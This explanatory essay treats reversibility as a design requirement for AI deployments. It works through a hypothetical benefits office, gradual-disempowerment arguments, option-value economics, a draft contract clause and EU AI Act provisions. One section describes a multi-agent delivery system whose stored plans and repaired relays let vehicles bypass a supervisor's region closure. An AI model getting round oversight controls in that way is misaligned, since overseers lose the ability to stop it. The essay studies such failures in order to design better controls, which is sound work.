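# Reversibility as a design requirement for AI systems and deployments

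## What it means to be able to take a task back from an AI system

Reversibility is the practical ability to withdraw a task from an AI system within a stated time and at a stated cost, while keeping a stated level of service. Organisations that hand work to an AI system usually keep the right to stop using it, but over the following years they may lose the staff, skills, records or alternative suppliers they would need to do the work another way. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should. Making reversibility a design requirement means specifying, building and testing a way to take the task back before it is needed, much as an organisation would plan for security or accessibility.

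A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a day, 3,000 of them urgent. A practised clerk handles 50 claims a day, so the 200 claims clerks it used to employ were exactly enough. The office then bought an AI system from a single provider. The system now handles 90% of the claims, and the office has cut its claims staff to 40.

The director may switch the system off at any time. If she does so on a Monday morning, the 40 remaining clerks will process 2,000 claims that day, a fifth of what arrives. Even if they handle only urgent claims, 1,000 urgent claims and all 7,000 others will go unanswered. By Friday evening the backlog will be 40,000. Rehiring everybody would not clear it, because 200 clerks can only keep pace with new arrivals. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the remaining 40 can still handle every kind of claim at full speed after years in which software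 did most of them.

The director has formal revocability, the legal or technical right to switch an AI system off, whether or not the work could continue without it. A contract and a switch are enough for that. She lacks reversibility, which requires a fallback, meaning another way of doing the work, whether with people, simpler software or another provider. Over the next five years, the fallback will change whenever a clerk retires or a training course closes, even though the contract clause will stay the same.

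Reversibility also depends on the conditions set for it. With money and eighteen months to recruit and train staff, the office could perhaps return to human processing, but it could not do so in a week. Nobody can check a claim that the deployment is "reversible" unless it comes with a time, a cost and a level of service.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and related fields, draws much the same distinction between authority and means from the perspective of public institutions. On Tran's account, an alternative is feasible only relative to a specified decision, acceptable service requirements, available resources and a time horizon. Two hypothetical hospitals illustrate the distinction. In one, an oversight committee can order the suspension of an AI system, but the hospital has no safe substitute for it. In the other, moving to a different system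 would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint. The benefits office resembles the first hospital, which has the authority to stop using the system but lacks the means.

Tran also ranks the evidence that an institution might offer, placing a tested export or migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise above a list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to terminate. The ranking is plausible, but it rests on argument, and the hospitals are imaginary. Tran reports that the published national indicators largely do not measure whether exit is feasible, so the review does not show how many real institutions are in the first hospital's position.

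### Four things an organisation may need to reverse

"Taking the task back" can mean reversing a single action, a model version, a choice of provider, or the handover of a whole function from people to AI. Each requires different means of reversal, held by different people. One bad month at the benefits office can show how the four cases differ.

An update to the model causes the system to refuse several hundred disability claims that it should have approved. The office finds the refusals, reopens the files and pays the money, which reverses most of the individual actions. For a claimant who lost her flat because the rent money did not come, the office can only take a compensating action, a later action that offsets an effect which cannot be undone. But correcting these decisions does not fix the faulty version of the model, which is still running and will refuse more claims tomorrow.

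So the office asks the provider for a rollback, a return to the earlier recorded state of the model, and the wrong refusals stop. This works as long as the provider keeps the old version available. If the provider retires it or triples the price, a rollback procedure doesn't help, and the office needs a different supplier. According to Tran, leaving a cloud provider may involve rewriting applications for another interface, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding the assets used to fine-tune models, and retraining staff. A government can keep full legal jurisdiction over a service and still be locked in, meaning it has no practical way to change providers without disrupting the service.

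Even if the office moves its claims to a rival's system in a single quarter, it still has only 40 clerks. If a court then rules that a human must decide every claim, or the rival's model turns out to have the same fault, being able to choose between two AI systems helps very little, because the office needs 200 people who know the benefit rules.

Even fully returning a task to people doesn't undo the errors the AI system has already made. If all 200 clerks returned to their desks, the system would make no further errors, but the woman who lost her flat would still be without it.

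These forms of reversal are independent because each has different requirements. Undoing an action depends on logs, on how the office set up the payment process, and on whether circumstances have since changed. Restoring a model version depends mostly on the provider. Changing provider depends on contracts, data formats and the existence of a competitor. Taking back the function depends on having people who have done the work recently enough to do it again. Rehearsing rollbacks every month gives an office good evidence about rollbacks, but none about whether it could manage without a model.

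### Gradual disempowerment

Whether people can take whole functions back from AI systems also matters to a larger argument about human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power, through a long series of delegations that each made sense to whoever made them. Most other scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden break, such as a system deceiving its developers or someone using one to build a weapon.

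Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these systems have always needed people in order to run, which they think is easy to miss because nobody has seen the systems run without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to keep them educated and reasonably content. Officials apply the law with some discretion, and security forces can refuse an order. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income, so it depends less on its citizens and can become more autonomous from them.

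If AI systems do the work instead, that tie weakens, and so do the deliberate forms of steering. Kulveit and colleagues name several pressures towards this. Firms that keep humans closely involved may lose to firms that do not. AI labour can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect it to be automated, which makes automation more necessary when it comes. This drift away from what people want can happen even if every AI system meets the specification of its own local goal.

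Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice a problem and use one institution to correct another, the remedy can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if AI displaces most workers and the state supports them with taxes on AI profits, households have income again, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

The director of the benefits office cut costs, and perhaps claimants get their answers sooner. Suppose every other office in the country also replaces its clerks with an AI system. Within a decade or so there may be no labour market for claims clerks and no courses that train them, and the provider may employ all the people who best understand how the rules work in practice. An office that planned to rehire 160 clerks in an emergency would then find nobody to hire, even though no director chose that outcome or could have prevented it alone.

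Reversibility matters because the argument depends heavily on disempowerment being permanent. People have often handed over work and been better off for it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process could disable the ordinary means of course-correction and leave humanity unable to recover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes existentially significant only if the loss is permanent and realistic means of restoration are gone. They describe a sequence that starts with the transfer of authority, continues through the erosion of human agency and the loss of the means of restoration, and ends in permanent disempowerment. Blocking an essential step lowers the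 risk of that pathway, they note, though other routes may stay open. A reversibility requirement is meant to prevent the loss of the means of restoration, one function at a time.

It is uncertain how much the ability to take tasks back could help prevent gradual disempowerment. The case that gradual disempowerment will happen rests on reasoning about incentives, supported by historical comparison, and a sceptic can accept that offices will shed staff while doubting the rest. The protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe also comes from institutions relying on people day to day, so a state that could return to human administration but never does has lost most of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. But even if gradual disempowerment never happens, an office that cannot answer its urgent claims without one supplier's software has a problem.

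### Earlier uses of the idea

In computing, the word "reversibility" already has a settled, narrower meaning. *Cloud computing*, a volume of standards from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, applies it to the end of a cloud service. The customer retrieves its data and its "application artefacts", then tells the provider that it may delete its own copies, and the provider does so after an agreed period. Backups stay in place until then in case the exit goes wrong. The definition comes from the reference architecture for cloud computing, ITU's *Information technology — Cloud computing* (2014), which is published jointly with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and remains in force. It doesn't cover staff or skills, so the benefits office could meet it perfectly and still end up with 10,000 claims a day, a complete copy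 of its files and 40 clerks.

French contract practice comes closer. When a customer outsources its computing, the contract often has a *clause de réversibilité*, which governs how the work moves to a new supplier or back in-house. France revised its standard terms for public IT contracts in 2021, and Numeum (2021), the trade body for French digital companies, listed *réversibilité* among the newly defined terms. Lefevre and Benabdel (2022) explain that these standard terms extend to the outsourcing of IT operations. A law firm's checklist, Derriennic Associés' *Clause de réversibilité dans les contrats IT* (2022), covers whether other suppliers must take part in the transfer "between systems and between teams", whether their contracts can move too, who coordinates everyone, and what it costs. The mention of teams improves on the cloud definition because it treats the work as something people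 do. But even if a clause obliges the outgoing supplier to help with the handover, whoever takes over the work still needs a team to do it.

The underlying problem is older than either usage. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology early on, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. Nobody in 1908 could have foreseen its effect on air quality, and once the effect was obvious, too much else depended on cars.

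Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage, and costs little to fix. He considered this equivalent to keeping one's options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. One remedy they recover is a preference for many small units over a few very large ones, because a system of small units leaves more ways to change direction. An office goes against this advice when it sends 90% of its claims through one provider.

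Collingridge conceded that this flexibility is expensive, and Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, challenges him on this. Resources are limited, so someone has to decide how much to spend on detecting and correcting errors. That decision requires an estimate of how often mistakes will occur and how bad they will be, which is the foresight Collingridge says people lack at the start. Some mistakes will be trivial, and sometimes, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, speed matters more than the ability to turn back. Croy's own view is more moderate. He thinks that most technologies allow some prediction, that spending on easy correction makes sense where experience shows failure would be serious, and that where little is known, at least some of the options under development should be correctable.

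This objection is a reason not to demand that every AI deployment be reversible, but it is much weaker against a demand about a particular task. The benefits office cannot forecast when or why it might have to do without its AI system. But it is better placed than a car maker in 1908, because it knows how many urgent claims arrive each day and how many a clerk can handle. Answering all of them by hand would take 60 clerks, 20 more than it employs, and it can work out what 20 more salaries would cost.

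## Deciding which deployments must be reversible

Twenty more clerks at €60,000 each would cost the benefits office €1.2 million a year, and in most years the office could manage without them. Economists have long studied whether it makes sense to pay for the ability to reverse a decision when one may never use it, and they first worked out the answer for land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

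Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a piece of land now or wait, when development is irreversible and the future value of the untouched land is uncertain. They argued that an owner who expects to learn more has a stronger case for waiting than one who does not. Claude Henry published much the same result that year. Economists call the extra value of waiting "option value".

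The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. Clearing the forest later rather than now is worth 140. Never clearing it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it does not. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely. An owner who leaves the forest standing today but must decide now whether to clear it later can expect at most 190, the average of 320 and 60. An owner who can wait to find out what the forest contains will keep a precious forest and clear an ordinary one, so she can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. Being able to decide later is therefore worth 40.

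Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is the later payoff from keeping the land, C is the later payoff from clearing it, and E is the average over everything that might happen, then:

option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

An owner who can wait gets the better of K and C in every case, while an owner who decides in advance gets whichever is better on average. So option value is never negative, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Waiting can still be a mistake, because the owner gives up the crops in the meantime. Irreversibility makes an action less attractive, but the action may still be worth taking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid irreversible actions.

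Fisher points out that the option has value only if the owner will learn something and can still act on it. If the director of the benefits office would keep the AI system no matter what she learned, keeping spare clerks gives her no option value. Tran applies a similar idea to public institutions, "retained option value", which is how far an institution can in practice change course after committing its resources.

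The forest's owner learns by waiting, but an office learns how well an AI system handles its claims mostly by giving it claims. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If people can learn only by going ahead, they have a stronger reason to go ahead at least partly. But the office can reverse its decision to switch on the software, and takes the irreversible step only when it lets 160 clerks go. It could have kept the clerks for a year while it ran the system on most of its claims, and learned nearly everything it could from the deployment. Option value is therefore a reason to delay the redundancies rather than the software.

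### Whether the spare clerks are worth €1.2 million

The original result assumes an all-or-nothing choice. It may not hold when the choice is one of degree, such as how many clerks to keep, so the office has to calculate the answer for its own case.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of losing the AI system for a long time, perhaps because the provider collapses or a court intervenes. The 20 clerks cost €1.2 million a year and are needed, on average, in one year out of 20, so they are worth their salaries if they prevent at least €24 million of harm when the system is lost. If the loss lasts 60 working days, an office without them will leave 60,000 urgent claims unanswered, at 1,000 a day. The clerks therefore break even if an unanswered urgent claim does €400 of harm on average, which is not a high figure for a claimant who can't pay her rent.

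Most of this harm falls on claimants, their families and their landlords. If the office bears only a quarter of it, through costs such as compensation and emergency overtime, it will keep the clerks only if the total harm is above €96 million, or €1,600 a claim. If the total is between €24 million and €96 million, the office would save money by letting the clerks go, even though the public would gain from keeping them. The requirement therefore has to be a mandate set by somebody who counts all of the harm, because the office will count only its own share.

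The 5% is a guess. It implies one long loss every 20 years, and nobody has observed offices like this one for that long. At 1%, the clerks are worth their cost only if a long loss would do more than €120 million of harm, and the office will keep them only if it would do more than €480 million. At 20%, these thresholds fall to €6 million and €24 million. The office's threshold is four times the public's at any probability, as long as the office bears a quarter of the harm. The claim that offices will protect themselves too little is therefore fairly robust, but nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether this office should employ these 20 clerks.

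The calculation assumes that the clerks will avert all of the harm, which is optimistic, but it counts only one reason for wanting them. The office might also want to pull back because the price has tripled or because the system treats some claimants unfairly. Better option theory probably won't settle the matter. The OECD reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world, but it also cites a small survey about a lake in Iowa in which the value of waiting to learn was very large. This evidence is thin and mixed. The office would benefit most from a decent estimate of what happens to people whose urgent claims go unanswered.

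Firms also know more about their own systems than regulators do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that scales up a technology it can never scale back. The firm learns by scaling and by waiting, and it may care less than society does about any harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period that the regulator adjusts as it learns more. The regulator can set the cap without knowing what the firm believes or how much of the harm the firm takes into account. A comparable rule for benefits offices might limit how many clerks an office may cut each year and relax the limit as evidence comes in.

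This result makes a mandate easier to design, but the regulator still has to make its own guess about how likely the technology is to prove harmful. The comparison is also loose, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the technology can never be scaled back, which is what a reversibility requirement tries to change.

### Sorting systems by what would happen without them

An office doesn't need spare staff for the program that suggests meeting times. Firms therefore need some form of triage to separate such tools from the claims system. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers one, written mainly for British financial firms.

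The firm first lists the AI components behind each of its important services, including any built into purchased products. It rates each component's criticality, meaning how badly the service would suffer if the component failed. It then classifies each component by how the service could continue without it. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable time and effort. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules. It is "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.

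| Tier | Criticality | If the AI component is lost | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable fallback | Seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit, tell the board, and work to get the component out of this tier |
| 2 | High | A fallback or substitute exists | Set limits for running without the component, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | No workable fallback | Contain it, and watch for it spreading into critical services |
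| 4 | Low | A substitute exists | Ordinary monitoring |

One of Shelby's examples is a payments firm that used to monitor transactions with a rules engine, software that applies fixed rules written by people, and now uses a machine-learning model instead. Criticality is high, and if the firm has scrapped the old engine and has no other non-AI method, the model is irreducible and belongs in tier 1. The firm should get assurance about the model and its provider. It should also watch for silent degradation, since a model can keep returning answers on time while those answers slowly get worse. Finally, it should plan how to continue without the model, perhaps by maintaining fallback rules, or else openly accept the exposure.

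If the firm had kept the rules engine in working order, the same model would sit in tier 2. The tier therefore depends on both the AI system and what the firm did with the old method. It can also change without anybody noticing. In another of Shelby's examples, a firm's customer-service assistant starts in tier 2 because a staffed contact centre could take over the work. If the firm then trims the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards tier 1.

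The benefits office has made the same mistake. Its 40 clerks can't answer even the urgent claims by hand, so the claims system is in tier 1. The €1.2 million is the cost of moving the system to tier 2 by increasing the staff to 60 clerks.

The classification is reliable only if the answer about the fallback is accurate. Shelby warns that firms routinely cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure without keeping the human route staffed and practised. A fallback that exists in documents but lacks the staff, skill or practice to work should leave the system in tier 1, whatever is recorded in the register. The ratings are also coarse, as Shelby acknowledges, and a manager who would prefer to stay out of tier 1 has plenty of room to interpret "high" and "low" accordingly.

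### Testing a role before automating it

A firm that decides which systems must be reversible after it already depends on them may find that the clerks who used to do the work have gone. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a test for a firm to use earlier, while it is still deciding whether to automate a role. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, but their test is a research proposal, not the bank's policy.

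A role goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails. The four risk scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

| Check | What the firm scores | Needed to pass | Outcome if the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | Net benefit of automating | At least 15% | Preserve: keep the human role |
| Gate 2 | Loss of know-how that nobody can write down | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
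| Gate 3 | Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Gate 4 | Exposure to present or future regulation | Below 0.70 | Hybrid: AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Gate 5 | Loss of trust among customers, staff and the public | Below 0.70 | Augment: a person decides and AI assists |
| Composite | Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

A role that passes every check gets the verdict "automate" and is re-evaluated every quarter. The composite check catches roles with several moderate risks. A role that scores 0.65 on all four clears every gate, but its average of 0.65 fails the composite check, so it still needs a supervisor.

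Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four back-office roles. Automating each would save 50%, so a firm that looked only at savings would automate all four. Invoice entry passes easily, with a composite score of 0.10. Triage of failures in live computer systems scores 0.82 on resilience because it has no manual fallback, can tolerate only an hour of downtime and supports five automated systems, so the firm should preserve the role. Coaching for managers fails on trust, with a score of 0.83, and AI may only assist. Senior reviews of software architecture score 0.80 for lost know-how because they require ten years of context that only a handful of people have.

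They justify setting cautious thresholds with the same option-value argument. A firm that keeps a role can still automate it next year, but if it removes the role and regrets doing so, the know-how may be gone.

The numbers deserve less confidence than the reasoning. The weights come from discussions among the lab's own experts, and the four roles are stylised profiles. A study comparing the protocol's verdicts with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. No one has measured whether two analysts would fill in the protocol's 40 fields the same way. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues show that the thresholds could rise by 14% without changing any of the four verdicts, which is evidence that the verdicts are stable but not that they are right.

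The resilience score also has problems that matter for reversibility. Having a manual backup changes it by only 0.10. A loan-approval role with no manual fallback, a 24-hour tolerance for downtime and three dependent systems scores 0.61 and passes gate 3. One part of the formula also seems to be reversed. A role whose holder notices new kinds of threat scores about 0.17 lower than an otherwise identical role whose holder doesn't, which makes it easier to automate, even though an organisation would surely miss that person more. The error, if it is one, is larger than the 0.12 margin by which incident triage fails the gate.

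Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also propose projecting the scores forward. A role with a regulatory score of 0.62 passes today, but if the score rises by 0.05 a year, it will reach 0.77 in three years. The firm may therefore automate the role now but must reassess it then. They assume that the resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable and firms maintain their manual procedures. At an office that has stopped maintaining them, the risk would more likely rise.

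An organisation could sensibly follow the Santander protocol on when to assess a deployment and Shelby on the main test to apply. Before removing any staff, it should establish whether a critical service could continue without the AI system. If the service couldn't, good scores on other measures should not make up for that.

### Cost, competition and bad old processes

Reversibility costs money even when the organisation never uses it. The office saves €9.6 million a year in salaries by employing 160 fewer clerks, before the cost of the AI system. Keeping twenty spare clerks would use up an eighth of that saving. This expense would not be worthwhile for a minor task, so the requirement should apply only to critical ones. A fallback may also cost much less than clerks, as in the case of the payments firm, which could have kept its old rules.

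Some reversibility may pay for itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Later models will be better, but a firm that deploys now captures only a fraction of the improvement, depending on how easily it can swap parts of its system. If the best available model improves from 100 to 200, a firm that captures a fifth of the gain has a system performing at 120, and one that captures nine-tenths has a system performing at 190. Above a certain fraction, deploying immediately is better than piloting or waiting. A replaceable model therefore makes early adoption more worthwhile, as well as making it easier to leave a provider. This is a theoretical result from an author at an investment firm, and it covers only replacing one AI system with another, so the spare clerks don't bring the same benefit.

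Competition is a harder problem. An insurer that keeps spare claims handlers has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers won't see the difference until something goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own proposals. Limiting AI influence often means giving up something valuable, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to get round the limits. Companies may hand authority to AI systems whatever the law requires. If only some countries limit AI influence, the most powerful economies could end up being the ones whose people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones on the way to something better.

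A legal requirement binds all the insurers in one country, so the careful one no longer loses business to its domestic rivals. Requiring reversibility also sacrifices far less than limiting use. The office would still let software answer 90% of its claims, and it would pay €1.2 million a year, where a ban on the software could cost it several times as much. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, it should therefore be less tempted to cheat. But none of this helps against competitors abroad. And as AI systems become cheaper and better, the spare clerks will look more wasteful every year, and the easiest way to cut the expense will be to keep the fallback only on paper. The requirement might work for a decade and then fail, which would still be useful if people spent the decade finding a more durable safeguard.

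The option of returning to human processing can be worth keeping even if the 200 clerks were worse than the AI system, perhaps because they were slow, lost files and treated similar claimants differently. Those faults are a good reason to use the software on an ordinary day, but when it is unavailable, claimants get no answer at all without the clerks. People also tend to fail on different occasions from machines. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that AI systems are prone to fail together in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and that human roles provide a layer of protection that doesn't share those failures. A clerk who makes more mistakes than the model in a normal week may still be the better choice in a week when a faulty update makes the model refuse valid disability claims.

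The fallback can also be simpler software or a second provider instead of the old process. Some tasks, such as checking millions of payments as they happen, may never have had a human process to return to, so the organisation has to find one of these alternatives. If it can find neither, Shelby advises planning an exit and working to make the provider replaceable. An organisation that has not yet handed the task over can also decide not to.

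## Writing the requirement

The usual assurance about a critical AI system is that a human can override it. The benefits office could truthfully say this today, because any clerk can open a file and change a decision, and the director can switch the whole system off. But the assurance would still be true if she did so on a Monday and 1,000 urgent claims went unanswered.

A requirement is testable if some possible result would show that the office had failed it. Here only a broken switch would show that, because the assurance doesn't include a number of decisions, a deadline or a level of service. The 40 clerks can decide 2,000 claims a day, and they already get 1,000 a day that the system doesn't handle. That leaves them time to review 1,000 of the system's 9,000 daily decisions, or one in nine. Two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as being able to override the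 system.

### A clause for the benefits office

A testable clause needs enough detail for an inspector to run a test and count the results. The office's clause might read:

1. *Function covered.* Deciding benefit claims, including sorting urgent claims from the rest.
2. *Who may order a reversal.* The director or, in her absence, the head of claims may withdraw the AI system from all or part of this work, without the provider's consent. The work may return to the system only after an independent reviewer approves this on new evidence.
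3. *Triggers.* They must order a reversal if the system is down for four working hours, if a weekly check of 400 refusals finds more than 20 wrong, or if a court requires it. They may order one at any other time.
4. *Time allowed.* The office must reach the service floor on the first full working day after the order, and be able to hold it for 60 working days.
5. *Service floor.* Each working day, the office must decide 3,000 urgent claims without the AI system. In a daily sample of 100 decisions, at least 95 must be correct.
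6. *Losses accepted.* The other 7,000 claims a day may wait. Successful claimants will receive everything owed from the date they applied.
7. *Resources assumed.* 60 practised clerks at work each day, each deciding 50 claims; files and software that work without the AI system; a claim form that identifies urgent claims by fixed rules; and up to €1.62 million a year for extra staff.
8. *Events that require a recheck.* The office must test its compliance again if it has fewer than 60 practised clerks available, if urgent claims average more than 3,000 a day, if the benefit rules change, or if an update changes what the AI system does or which of the clerks' tools rely on it.

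With only 40 clerks, the office would fail a test of this clause on the first day.

Writing the clause also reveals dependencies that are easy to miss. If the AI system identifies the urgent claims, then on the day it is withdrawn, staff have to find 3,000 of them among 10,000. At a minute per claim, sorting would take about 22 clerks all day. The clause therefore depends on a form that sorts claims by fixed rules. It also depends on having 60 clerks at work. If a tenth of the clerks are ill or on leave, the office has to employ 67, and the extra staff cost €1.62 million a year instead of €1.2 million.

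Some of the triggers are compulsory because managers may hesitate to act. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) points out that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when stopping and restarting are expensive. He also argues that many employees will only dare to reject an AI system's result if their organisation backs them. A director who is required to act once the check finds 21 wrong refusals doesn't have to defend doing so.

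If the backlog grows by 7,000 claims each working day, 420,000 people will be waiting after 60 working days, and whoever approves the clause has to accept that loss. If the number is too high, the office needs a way to restore full service sooner, perhaps through a second provider. Restoring it after 20 working days would cut the number to 140,000. The office also needs separate rules on what it can undo when the system has already made wrong decisions.

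### When a control still operates but no longer works

An office that passes the test this year may fail it next year, even if it still has the switch and the staff. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) examines this problem in systems of several AI agents that learn, share memory and delegate tasks to one another.

In their example, such a system runs a delivery network. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every dispatch needs a fresh route, so a human supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Then the checkers start keeping verified routes as reusable plans, and the repair agents learn to restore failed communication relays. Deliveries speed up and everything stays within the rules. But the next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker passes a stored plan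 through a repaired relay to a dispatcher, and vehicles drive in. No agent has exceeded its role. Han and Boyle call the control "operable but ineffective" because the supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer stops deliveries.

In a comparison network, the supervisor adds a second control before the first one fails. The interface that sends out vehicles accepts a request only if it carries a current authorisation for that region. Checkers may keep their old plans, but nobody can act on them without new permission. The two networks look identical on speed and compliance, and only an attempt to close a region would reveal the difference.

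Han and Boyle define reversibility using a ceiling on risk and a floor on service. If J is an intervention that the supervisor is authorised to make, the interventions that count are

F = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that a specified prohibited effect still happens within a fixed period, allowing for a declared list of ways the agents might adapt. Its ceiling is ε. Service(J) is the useful work that continues, and its floor is u. The system remains reversible as long as F contains at least one intervention after every change.

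Suppose a faulty update at the benefits office makes the system refuse valid disability claims, which make up 1,000 of the 9,000 claims it handles each day. The prohibited effect is that these refusals continue, and the service floor is 3,000 urgent claims a day.

| Intervention | Risk that the faulty refusals continue | Urgent claims decided per day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | High | 3,000 |
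| Move only disability claims to the 40 clerks | None | 3,000 |
| Switch the system off, with 40 clerks | None | 2,000 |
| Switch the system off, with 60 clerks | None | 3,000 |

Moving the disability claims works because the 40 clerks have just enough time for another 1,000 claims. The "revocability frontier" is the lowest risk that the supervisor can achieve at each level of service. With 40 clerks, the office can keep deciding 3,000 urgent claims with no risk of this fault. If the fault spreads to every kind of claim, moving one kind no longer helps, and the office can remove the risk only by cutting back to 2,000 urgent claims. F is then empty, even though the switch still works.

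A seemingly harmless change can also shift the frontier. Suppose the clerks' software starts to show the AI system's suggested decision beside each file, and busy clerks accept it. The director can still move disability claims to people, but the wrong refusals will continue, much as the vehicles kept entering the closed region. The office's clause therefore requires a recheck whenever an update changes which of the clerks' tools rely on the AI system.

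In Han and Boyle's example the agents do all the work, so shutting everything down satisfies any limit on risk but fails any service floor above zero. The office can meet its clause with the system switched off, provided it has 60 clerks. Han and Boyle's definition is weaker than the office's clause in one respect, because the AI system itself could provide the remaining service. An organisation could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to manage without its provider.

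A control can also work without anyone having good reason to rely on it. Han and Boyle call an intervention "effective" if it meets both limits in the actual situation, and "justified" if it would meet them in every situation consistent with the records. In the delivery network, the authorisation check may still stop every vehicle, but if the records omit a case where one agent delegated its dispatch authority to another, the supervisor can't rule out a way around the check. Similarly, the benefits office might have a list of 60 clerks with no record of when each last decided a claim. All 60 may be in good practice, but the office can't confirm that from the list.

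They propose that the supervisor keep a "revocability record" for each control. The record lists the intervention, the effects it blocks, the adaptations it allows for, the evidence that it works, the service it must preserve and the events that require a recheck. For the authorisation check, any new relay or new delegation of dispatch authority would require one. People would consult the record before installing an update, and whoever proposes the update would have to declare which controls it preserves, replaces or leaves in doubt.

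Han and Boyle recommend that the supervisor switch to a new control before an update weakens the old one. The supervisor tests that the replacement blocks the prohibited effect while keeping the required service, receives the right to use it, carries over any restriction already in force, and only then retires the old control. If the benefits office wanted to replace its extra clerks with a second provider, it would first have that provider decide 1,000 urgent claims a day in a trial, then sign a contract that lets the director call on it, and let the clerks go only after that.

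Han and Boyle also suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it, since stopping can be reasonable on evidence too weak to justify a restart. The office's clause therefore requires independent approval before the work goes back. Han and Boyle add that someone has to be responsible for choosing ε and u, because the people who gain from faster work may not bear the risk. For the same reason, the benefits office shouldn't choose its floor alone.

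All of this is a research agenda, and Han and Boyle report no experiments. They outline a study in which researchers would make several copies of one system, let each develop differently, issue the same restriction to all, and compare how much service and how many prohibited effects remain. They concede that the authorisation check is easy to add once someone knows about the bypass, and that the hard part is finding the bypass in advance. A worst case calculated over a declared list of adaptations will miss whatever nobody thought to list. The revocability record could still be useful without the mathematics, since an office can write down what its fallback depends on without estimating any probabilities.

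### What existing texts require

The best-known texts on controlling AI systems mostly require a way to stop them, and say little about who does the work afterwards.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 14 thus requires that people can stop the system, but not that the service can continue without it. The claims system could comply fully whether the office employed 40 clerks or only the people needed to oversee it.

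Article 15 comes slightly closer. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A backup could keep the service going, but the article doesn't require one, and a second server running the same faulty model might qualify. Recital 75 of the Act, in a copy published by DATUREX, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation, which again means stopping it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these robustness provisions more generally.

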